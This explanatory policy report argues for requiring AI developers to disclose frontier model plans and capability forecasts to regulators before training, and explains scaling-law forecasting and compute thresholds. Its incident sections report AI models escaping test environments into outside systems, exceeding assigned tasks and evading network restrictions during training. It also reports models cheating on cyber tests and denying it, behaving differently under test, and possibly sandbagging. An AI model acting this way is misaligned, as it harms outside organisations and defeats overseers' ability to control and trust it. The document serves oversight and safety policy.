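# Requiring AI developers to disclose frontier model capabilities to regulators before training

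## What is disclosure before training, and why ask for it then?

Disclosure before training is a proposed legal duty for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Before starting the computation that produces a new model, a company would send a regulator a confidential file describing the size of that computation, what the company expects the model to be able to do, which tests support that expectation, and what safeguards will be in place. Most of AI developers' current duties begin later, when a company starts using a model internally or offers it to the public.

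The idea goes back at least to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), which proposed registration and reporting requirements so that regulators could see what was under development. It defined "frontier" models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition uses "could" because many of the proposed practices apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. The paper also listed risk assessments before training among the stricter standards that future models would probably need, while acknowledging that such practices were "nascent".

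At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models across the lifecycle, including, "as appropriate, before and during training". The promise was voluntary and did not specify the details. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, tried to supply them by listing what a company could share before a training run starts.

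### How a frontier model is made

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers, and for the largest models it lasts weeks or months. Well before a run begins, the company secures a cluster of specialised chips, assembles data and runs small experiments to settle the design. Engineers measure the size of a run in compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Compute is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip completes per second, times the length of the run in seconds. A company can therefore estimate it in advance, which is one reason lawmakers use it to decide which runs a law covers.

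The run begins with pretraining, in which the computer works through an enormous body of text and other data, adjusting the model's parameters to better predict the next word or piece of a word. This produces surprisingly broad abilities, which post-training then shapes and extends. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. A developer can put the same pretrained model through post-training several times, with quite different results.

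Developers and outside specialists also run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, especially in dangerous areas such as biology and cyberattacks. A common cyber evaluation asks the model to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. Testers usually switch off the safeguards a released version would have, to find out the most the model can do.

Around the same time, the developer's own staff may start using the model, such as to write code or do AI research. Internal use can precede release by months, and some models are never released. Release means giving outside users access through an app, a programming interface or published weights. These stages overlap a good deal, since developers test half-trained versions and often continue post-training while staff are already using the model.

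### Four duties on one timeline

Proposals for regulating this process often run together four duties that ask different things of a developer at different times.

| Duty | When it applies | What the developer does | Can training go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Before the run | Tells the regulator that it plans a run, with its dates, size and location | Yes |
| Disclosure | Before the run | Hands over evidence about expected capabilities, supporting tests and safeguards | Yes |
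| Approval | Before the run, or before a later stage such as release | Waits until the regulator agrees | Only after agreement |
| Pre-release testing | After training, before release | Gives testers access to the finished model | Training is already over |

Belfield's list covers both notification and disclosure. The start and end dates, the expected compute, and the location and ownership of the computing cluster are facts about a plan that would fit on a single page. Other items require evidence or judgement, including a description of the training data and whether it contains biological sequences, the expected capability level and how close it is to any risk threshold, the plan for monitoring the model during training, the security measures, and the evaluators' names and how many weeks they will have.

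A regulator that received both the plans for a training run and a forecast of the model's capabilities could check one against the other, which notification alone would not allow. The expected capability should be roughly in proportion to the compute, the amount of data and the length of the run, so the regulator would have reason to question a company that announced an enormous run but forecast a modest model.

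Approval goes much further, because it obliges the regulator to decide. Anderljung and colleagues raised the possibility of licensing the development of frontier models as well as their deployment. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed something close to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). His principles for legislation would require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or starts using one internally, and would let the government block training that presents an unacceptable risk to the public. A power to block is milder than approval, since the run proceeds unless the regulator steps in.

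Even so, the power requires someone to judge the risk of a model that nobody has built. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that contested judgement calls seem unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment. He still supported the power because he considered it better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits. This difficulty matters less for disclosure alone, since a regulator who only receives a file can remain unsure about it, ask for more and prepare.

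### The case for acting before training

Several kinds of harm can occur before a model is released, so a rule that takes effect at release comes too late to prevent them. Once the weights exist, anyone who steals them has the model, whether or not the developer has added the planned safeguards. Internal use can also do damage, especially when a company uses a model to work on its own software or on the research that leads to the next model. In 2026, a series of incidents showed that even testing models for dangers can cause harm outside the company.

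The best-known incident came to light on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw and then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. At least one was unreleased, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

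Anthropic then searched its own records, starting with about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations, and found three cases in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. A fourth case, from January, turned up in August among transcripts that the first search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers in all four cases had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

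The UK government's AI Security Institute gave another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, a simulated break-in to perform. The institute deliberately gave the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

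On 20 September, during training, an internal OpenAI research model working on a question in a restricted environment found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, however, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the company resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

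These episodes are clear evidence against relying only on a duty that starts at release, since it wouldn't cover an unreleased model under test. It is less clear that a file sent to a regulator before training would have prevented them. In Anthropic's four cases, the file would presumably have described test environments cut off from the internet, because Anthropic believed they were, and a regulator could not have seen the misconfiguration by reading it. The September incident supports the proposal better. A regulator who read that an automatic shutdown would stop a misbehaving run could have asked whether anyone had tested it, while a duty attached to a finished model would have come too late to prompt that question.

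Some safeguards are also much cheaper to build in before training starts. A company can leave biological sequences out of the training data or strengthen the security of a cluster. If it waits until after the run, it may have to train the model again. OpenAI abandoned its training run for the model in the September incident and planned a new one with further improvements to alignment (how reliably the model acts as its developers intend).

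Financial incentives have the same effect. By the end of a training run, the company has spent heavily and its competitors are close behind, so any finding against the model threatens the investment. The company may be tempted to read ambiguous test results generously, or to patch the model and release it. If doubts arose before the run, it would only have to change its plans. This argument rests on incentives, and nobody has measured how strong the pressure is. OpenAI's decision to scrap a run shows that a company can resist it.

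Belfield adds that early disclosure gives governments time to prepare. Government evaluators who know when a training run will end can have staff ready, and cyber agencies can help guard the cluster while it is in use. If a company also names its evaluators in advance and says how long they will have, others can hold it to that plan when the model is finished.

### The case against

The obvious objection is that regulators have no model to examine yet. The only evidence about an untrained model comes from forecasts and from tests on smaller or older models. Belfield concedes that perfect prediction is impossible and that surprises happen during training, so he wants companies to describe how they will monitor a training run as well as what they expect from it. Anderljung and colleagues thought that, because nobody can reliably predict which models will be dangerous, regulators should assume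 that the next generation could be.

Plans also change. A disclosure describing the run that OpenAI abandoned in September would have been out of date within days. Post-training adds to the problem because the most important decisions may come long after pretraining has begun. When OpenAI slowed down in August, after the Hugging Face breach, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer. A single disclosure before pretraining could miss all of this. The natural fix is to require updates when the plan changes materially, or a new disclosure before a large round of post-training, though each added requirement brings the duty closer to continuous supervision.

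Another argument is that checks after training serve the same purpose with better evidence. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that this version "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had already paid for the model but withheld it after measuring what it actually did, which gave the company better evidence than any forecast made before training could have.

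The case supports the sceptics, and it weakens the claim that developers will always release a model they have already spent money on. But holding the model back protected the public only from the risks of release. Someone could still have stolen the model, and OpenAI's staff had already run it to find out that it took unauthorised actions. OpenAI also made the decision itself and could have chosen to release the model.

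Companies may also object to the burden. Belfield answers that a frontier run already takes so much planning that the developer will have nearly all of the information, and that writing it up would cost a small fraction of what the run costs. That seems right for dates and compute, but less obviously so for a reasoned forecast of capabilities, which a company might prepare far more cautiously for a regulator than for itself. The proposed file would be confidential because several of the items are commercially sensitive. Whether trade-secret law would let a developer withhold those items is a separate question.

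### The start of training as a decision point

Disclosure before training is more than paperwork only if companies sometimes reconsider runs they have planned, as Anthropic did. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. According to the passage of his essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of security and alignment than it had reached. It wanted at least six weeks to improve both, in particular the protection of the model's weights, though no incident had prompted the delay.

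Anthropic compared its safeguards with a model it had not yet trained, found them inadequate and waited. A disclosure file would contain nearly the same comparison. But Anthropic set the standard, judged whether it had met it and chose how long to wait, and no law required any of this. In Fortune (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had complained about an earlier round of slowdowns. He wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

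The six-week delay probably did little to slow AI progress. Lifland's group estimated that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. The effect was small because the rest of Anthropic's research continued during the delay. The group's modelling suggests that a rule about internal use would slow progress more. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between finishing a frontier model and using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. If that wait stayed in force throughout the coming period of rapid progress, the group estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks.

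These numbers come from one group's model and carry wide uncertainty. They also measure only when capabilities arrive, not any improvement in Anthropic's security during those six weeks. If they are roughly right, a duty to disclose at the start of training would do little to slow AI development, and its supporters should defend it by what developers and regulators get done before the run begins. The same estimate suggests that a review lasting a few weeks would delay progress only slightly for society. The delay might matter more to the developer. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

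## What can anyone know about a model's capabilities before it is trained?

The time before a training run is useful to a regulator only if someone can reliably predict something about the resulting model. To forecast an ability, the developer estimates how well the model will predict text, works out what that implies for a task such as breaking into a network, and then allows for what post-training will add. Developers can forecast how well a model will predict text very accurately. Their record on particular tasks is mixed, and large systematic studies of the gains from post-training are little more than a year old.

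### Predicting the loss

A model's loss measures how far off its predictions of the next piece of text are, on average. A lower loss is better. For models built in the same way, loss falls along a smooth curve as compute increases. Researchers call this curve a scaling law:

L(C) = E + A·C^(-α)

C is the training compute in FLOP, and L(C) is the loss of a model trained with that much compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict every next word of a text. A sets the size of the loss that compute can reduce, and α (alpha) sets how fast that loss shrinks as compute grows. The developer finds E, A and α by training a series of small models and fitting the curve to their losses.

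Suppose the fit gives E = 1.7 and α = 0.05, and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a loss of 2.00. The part that compute can still reduce is then 0.30, which makes A about 4.8. Using 100 times as much compute multiplies that part by 100^(-0.05), or about 0.79, and leaves 0.24. The forecast loss for a 10^26 FLOP run is therefore about 1.94.

The best-known public demonstration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, the company fitted a law of this form to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The law accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal OpenAI code that was not in the training data. The forecast used no partial results from the run, so OpenAI could have recorded it before the run began.

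Scaling laws fitted to small models can be unreliable, though. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and tested them on a model of 268 million. Accuracy depended heavily on how thoroughly they had tuned the training settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters. They got an accurate law when they tried 256 combinations of settings at each model size, but could not recover a usable one with 4 or 16. Even with 256, independent estimates that agreed closely near the data diverged when extended much further, mainly because their values for E differed.

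Larger models were less sensitive to their settings, so a frontier developer's test runs are probably less erratic. But a regulator should ask how thoroughly the developer tuned its small runs and how far the forecast extrapolates beyond the largest one.

### From loss to a task

A loss of 1.94 means little to a regulator who wants to know whether a model could attack a power company. The developer also needs a second curve that links loss to success on a task, and small training runs may not determine that curve's shape.

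Suppose the developer in this example tests its small models on 500 hacking problems and tries fitting two curves to the results. Both curves use the quantity s = 0.02·e^(60·(2.00 − L)), which grows quickly as the loss L falls. The uncapped curve gives a success rate of s/(1 + s), which can climb towards 100%. The capped curve gives s/(1 + 5s), which levels off at 20%. Success might level off this way if most of the problems required a skill that models don't gain by getting better at predicting text.

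| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Success, uncapped curve | Success, capped curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2.08 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 10^23 | 2.04 | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| 10^24 | 2.00 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 10^25 | 1.97 | 12% | 8% |
| 10^26 | 1.94 | 45% | 16% |

If the largest test run used 10^24 FLOP, the uncapped curve implies that its model solves about ten of the 500 problems, and the capped curve about nine. No test of that size could distinguish the two curves. But at 10^26 FLOP, one forecast is nearly three times the other, and the two might require quite different safeguards.

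Small errors in the loss forecast can also noticeably change the forecast success rate. If the developer had assumed that E was 1.5 and fitted the law to the same losses at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the predicted loss at 10^26 FLOP would have fallen only from 1.938 to 1.933, but the success rate forecast from the uncapped curve would have risen from 45% to 53%.

Researchers have seen much larger misses with real models than in this invented example. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted a standard curve to the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and used it to predict the 32-billion-parameter version's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The curve predicted a score close to 100%, but the model scored 12%.

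### How often task forecasts work

OpenAI also tried to predict how many problems GPT-4 would solve in HumanEval, a set of short coding exercises. It based its predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded them before GPT-4 finished training. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

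The exclusion of the hardest problems matters for disclosure because if small models never solve a problem, their results contain no trend to extend to larger ones. Small models probably also lack the dangerous abilities that most concern regulators, since a small model that could carry out a serious attack would already be a cause for alarm.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined the results of an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 of 46 tasks (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or no trend. Details of the experimental set-up also mattered. One multiple-choice test of common sense improved smoothly in one research group's experiments and erratically in another's, although the groups had used some of the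 same training data.

The 39% figure comes from one collection of fairly small models, and a task counts as predictable only if a simple transformation turns the results into roughly a straight line. A sudden S-shaped rise therefore counts as irregular even if a better method could predict it. For both reasons, 39% is not a general success rate for forecasters.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reports more optimistic results. The researchers ran 130 training experiments and tested the models on twelve benchmarks, or standard tests. They fitted a curve directly from compute to accuracy, without predicting the loss first, because a two-step forecast compounds the errors of both steps. For models trained with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used for fitting, the average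 error was about 2 percentage points. The largest error, on school mathematics problems, was 5.6 points.

These forecasts are good, but they cover only a 6.7-fold increase in compute. To stay within that range, a developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would need a comparable model trained with about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is itself a very large run. Krajewski's team also fitted the curves only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, so their method does not help forecast an ability that has yet to appear.

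van Adrichem and colleagues addressed that problem by making the tests easier. They gave small models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence each word of the answer, and varied the amount of help. Scores rose smoothly with more help, even for models that failed completely without it. The researchers then fitted one surface to compute and help together, and read off the prediction for a large model with no help.

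On three mathematics and expert-knowledge tests, this cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one series of models, runs of at most 10^20 FLOP were enough to predict the score of a 10^23 FLOP model to within 3 points. The standard method's prediction was 12 points too low, even with runs of up to 10^22 FLOP. The new method's average error on this series was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged several small runs of the same size with different random starting points, but about 10 points when they used only one run at most sizes.

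Another approach replaces the simple curve with a neural network that uses the loss on individual pieces of text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports errors 44% lower, on average, than those of standard curves across 66 tasks.

Poor methods partly explain the poor record of 2025, so a regulator should expect forecasts to improve. That improvement may not extend to forecasts of dangerous abilities. The hinting method needs problems with reliable worked solutions, which may not exist for an attack that no one has carried out. Van Adrichem's team did not try the method on safety tests, and the largest model they forecast used a thousandth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

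### Forecasting agents from past trends

An outsider can also forecast from earlier models' results, without seeing any of the developer's small runs. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of doing this on 38 models, using only earlier models' results to predict later ones. The best method estimated a general ability score from a model's release date, then converted that into a score on a particular test. Its typical error was about 8 points, compared with about 12 for predicting the test score directly from training compute.

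Release date probably did better because it captures improvements in training methods as well as growth in compute. A regulator could use such a trend as a rough check on a submission. If a developer forecast a score well below the trend for the model's planned release month, it would have to explain why.

The researchers then forecast how agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools, would perform at the start of 2026. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, they predicted a score of 55% with a simple set-up and 66% with the best available one. On SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix faults in real software, they predicted 54% and 87%. They warned that these forecasts might be too low because they did not account for the gains from letting a model compute for longer before answering.

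However, the public record is a weak basis for this kind of check. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones and turned into an audit of the evidence. It found that few records linked a model's resources to its capabilities, benchmarks changed between versions, and many observations came from the same few sources. Confidential submissions could eventually fix part of this, since the regulator would hold forecasts, compute figures and later test results for the same models.

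### What post-training adds

Even a good forecast of the pretrained model's capabilities would miss much of what the finished model can do. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that gains were shifting from larger pretraining runs to reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. Reinforcement learning is central to that shift. In a chess experiment with models of 20 to 680 million parameters, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that as total compute grew, the best-performing allocations tended to devote a larger share of it to reinforcement learning.

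A single, stable reinforcement-learning run can be quite predictable. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 hours of one run, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000 hours. But different training recipes levelled off at different levels of performance, and some that looked better early on ended up worse. Doing one calculation at higher numerical precision raised the predicted ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved. If a developer made this change after submitting a forecast to the regulator, the forecast would be out of date.

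Khatri's team mostly measured progress on problems similar to those used in training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks and ran into the two-curve problem in practice. They fitted two curves, one that keeps rising and one that levels off, to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and both fitted almost perfectly. When they extended training to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute, the run trained only on mathematics followed the rising curve more closely, while the run trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

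The side effects of training were even harder to predict. After two models from different companies received the same mathematics training, one improved on many unrelated tasks where the other got worse. This is a problem for a regulator, because a company may train a model to improve its mathematics or programming when the regulator is concerned about a different ability.

Earlier versions of a model help somewhat in predicting what a new version will be able to do. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared which problems models learned to solve in independent post-training runs that started from the same pretrained model. The gains from an existing run predicted those of a new one better than any measurement of the pretrained model did, but the typical correlations were only 0.50 and 0.33 for the two models studied. A company post-training a new frontier model for the first time has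 no earlier runs to use for comparison.

### What each kind of evidence can support

The preceding model is the best starting point because testers can examine it directly. Its scores set a minimum for what the company can already build, and its failures show where a small improvement might matter. In the worked example, testing a preceding model trained with 10^25 FLOP would give strong evidence about which curve is right, because the uncapped curve predicts that it solves about 62 of the 500 problems, while the capped curve predicts 41. The comparison works only if the two models are similar in design and data and testers use the same version of the test with the same tools.

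Small runs show whether the new design behaves as planned, and they support the loss forecast well. They support a task forecast only where the small models have some measurable success at the task, with or without hints. Their training data also has to match the main run's. Lourie and colleagues, in the 2026 study, relied on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have much the same abilities, but this holds only while the training data stays fixed. If the developer adds a large collection of chemistry papers for the main run, its small runs may be a poor guide to the final model's ability in chemistry.

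A regulator can check a developer's estimate of pretraining compute against the planned size of the model and its training data. Pretraining compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model is trained on. A model with 550 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would therefore need about 10^26 FLOP. The contents of the data may matter more than its size. Belfield suggests that developers also describe any steps they have taken against data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the training data. These disclosures can give the regulator a reason to ask about a particular ability, but they don't prove that the model will have it.

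Forecasts need error ranges, such as "45%, with an 80% chance of falling between 20% and 65%", so that a regulator can score them later. Over many forecasts, about four in five results should fall inside such ranges. The submission should also describe the developer's forecasts for its previous model and how they turned out, because the credibility of its ranges depends on that record. Otherwise a company could make its ranges so wide that it is never wrong. In 2023, OpenAI said it planned to record performance predictions for various capabilities before large training runs, and hoped that others would do the same.

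Tests of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, are much better evidence, but they come after the run has started. The file the developer submits before the run can contain only the schedule for these tests and the results the developer expects. The developer reports the actual results in later updates, which can show early on that the loss or a test score is outside its predicted range.

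A raw checkpoint can still look much weaker than the model it will become. It may solve a problem only once in 50 attempts, and reinforcement learning can make such rare successes common. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to early checkpoints. Its results suggest that the share of problems a checkpoint solves at least once in several attempts could indicate whether such training will help. Testers should therefore have checkpoints attempt each problem many times, and give some checkpoints a short round of post-training before testing them.

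This costs little compared with a frontier training run. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated-network test costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. A hundred attempts at each of five checkpoints would therefore cost roughly $1.5 million to $2.5 million.

### Why tests of the finished model can mislead too

Even a trained model cannot be tested perfectly, so it would be unfair to hold forecasts to the standard of a perfect test. A score depends partly on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting the best performance out of a model, such as by giving it better tools, better instructions or more attempts. With a simple set-up, Pimpale and colleagues got a score of about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in 2024. The best public set-up known to use the same model reached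 62.2%. A tester who saw only the lower score would have badly underestimated what a determined user could do with the model.

A score can also be too high. In July 2026, the UK institute reported on tests in which five frontier models had the chance to cheat on cyber tasks. Constantin (2026) writes in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. If a model finds the answer through a flaw in the test, its score is weak evidence of whether it could break into a real network by the intended route. Testers have to check the records of what the model did as well as its final score.

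Models may also behave differently when they identify a situation as a likely test, which would make good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Testers can look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes while planning its actions, but this may be getting harder. Tests of unreleased models by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

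The problem is most serious for tests of how a model chooses to act. In capability tests, the corresponding worry is that a model might deliberately do badly. A developer that bases its forecast for a new model on the previous model's low scores should therefore explain how it checked for deliberate underperformance, since any error in that check would carry over into the forecast.

These weaknesses reduce the advantage of testing a finished model over forecasting its capabilities before training, but they don't eliminate it. If a finished model completes an attack, that is more conclusive evidence of its capability than any forecast. A failure is harder to interpret, and a trend of rapid improvement may be a good reason to test the model again with more effort.

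### A specimen submission

The specimen submission below takes most of its headings from Belfield's list and adds the evidence behind the forecast and a plan for post-training. The company and all the figures are invented. The company would file the submission before pretraining starts, without needing approval.

| Item | What the company submits |
|---|---|
| Pretraining plan | 1 March to 10 June 2027; 10^26 FLOP; 550 billion parameters; 30 trillion tokens; location and owner of the computing cluster |
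| Post-training plan | Two rounds of reinforcement learning on programming and computer use, June to August; 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total |
| Data | Main sources and their shares; biological sequences removed, with the method used to check; steps against data poisoning |
| Preceding model | Trained with 10^25 FLOP; solved 11% of 500 hacking problems after pretraining and 24% after post-training; full test set-up and records attached |
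| Small runs | Eight sizes from 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, three runs at each, on the same data mixture as the main run |
| Loss forecast | 1.94, with an 80% range of 1.93 to 1.95 |
| Hacking forecast | 35% after pretraining (80% range: 15% to 50%); 55% after post-training (80% range: 25% to 80%) |
| Risk threshold | The company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards at 70%; estimated chance of reaching it: one in five |
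| Past accuracy | Every forecast made for the preceding model, beside the result |
| Checkpoint tests | After 25%, 50% and 75% of pretraining, at its end, and after each round of reinforcement learning; 100 attempts at each costly test |
| Monitoring and shutdown | Who watches the run, what triggers a pause, and the date and result of the last full test of the automatic shutdown |
| Security | Protection of the cluster, staff access and model weights, rated on the five-level scale of RAND, a research organisation |
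| Evaluators | Internal teams and outside bodies, their access and resources, and six weeks for final tests before release |

The hacking forecast is deliberately wide. The company has good evidence about the loss and one useful data point from the preceding model, but it knows much less about what reinforcement learning will do. The evidence doesn't support a narrower range. The wide range is still useful because a one-in-five chance of crossing the threshold is a good reason to prepare the stronger safeguards before training.

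The same is true of the shutdown entry, where the developer reports a test result that a regulator can check. A general promise to monitor the run would be hard to assess, though easy to write.

For the submission to stay useful, the company would have to update it when something happens that undermines the original forecast or the safeguards based on it:

- The company raises planned compute by more than 20%, or changes the model's design enough that the small runs no longer represent it.
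- It adds a data source relevant to a dangerous ability, or finds that its filters failed to remove one.
- The loss or a checkpoint score falls outside the predicted range. An unexpectedly low score counts as well, since it may point to a faulty test.
- It adds a round of reinforcement learning, substantially enlarges a planned one, or trains the model on a new kind of task.
- Testers find a better set-up that sharply raises the score of this model or the preceding one.
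- Staff are about to start using the model earlier, or for riskier work, than the submission described.
- A security breach occurs, an automatic shutdown fails, or the model gets out of its test environment.
- An evaluator withdraws, or the company cuts the time or access it had promised.
- The company abandons the run or starts again with a different plan.

The 20% figure is only an illustration, and a regulator would need to adjust it with experience. When the company reports should depend on the event. It can report planned changes, such as an enlarged round of reinforcement learning, before it makes them. It should send a surprising checkpoint score within a day or two and explain it later, because training may be continuing in the meantime.

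## Which training runs should trigger the duty?

A company needs to know before it starts a training run whether it must file a disclosure with the regulator. Most laws and bills on frontier AI set a compute threshold, usually 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and many add a test of the company's revenue or spending. Legislators designed most of these tests to decide which models and companies a law covers in general, so the tests need some adapting to trigger a duty that arises before training.

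Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, explain why compute is a popular choice. A developer can estimate it before training, and others can verify it afterwards. It is a number, so it leaves less to argue about than a judgement of risk. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also leaves out universities and most small companies. The paper acknowledges that compute is an imprecise guide to how harmful a model may be, and recommends using it only as a filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. That suits disclosure quite well, because a company caught by mistake only has to write up its plans, whereas an approval rule could hold up its training run.

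### Counting the compute

Written as a formula, the earlier rule of thumb for pretraining compute is

C ≈ 6ND

with N for parameters and D for training tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those N counts only the parameters in use.

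Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. Pretraining will take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is between 10^25 and 10^26.

The developer can check this figure against its hardware. If it has 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, and 40% of that capacity goes to useful work, the run will take about 52 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it will cost about $50 million. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP about $140 million.

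The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models accept either method. They call for an estimate of the total, accurate to within 30%, before the main pretraining run starts. With that margin, a developer that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP could end up using 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the EU's threshold. A regulator could avoid this problem by asking for a file whenever the top of the developer's estimated range crosses the threshold.

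The compute total also has to include later training. The EU AI Act counts all compute meant to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model). California's current law and the U.S. House of Representatives' pending *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

If the developer in the example uses another 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP on post-training, its total rises to 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP. It passes the 10^26 threshold when post-training is about 89% complete. By then pretraining is long over, and staff may already be using the model. A duty that arises only when the running total passes the threshold would come too late for the developer to disclose before training.

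The remedy is to count planned compute. A developer that plans from the start to do both pretraining and a large post-training round would file before pretraining. If it decides on the post-training round only after seeing the pretrained model, it would file before that round begins.

Existing definitions only partly achieve this. California's law covers a developer that has started training a model and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold. The FRONTIER Act covers a developer that has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company a tenth of the way through a run could therefore argue that it does not have a frontier model yet. Neither definition covers a company that has planned a training run but not started it.

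A law should say explicitly that the computation used to generate a model's attempts at a task during reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold, since this kind of training can't happen without it. Generating the attempts takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and updating the model on them takes about six. If post-training in the example uses 2.25 × 10^13 tokens, generation takes 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the updates take 5.4 × 10^25. If generation isn't counted, the model's total is 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

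### The thresholds so far

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on frontier AI.

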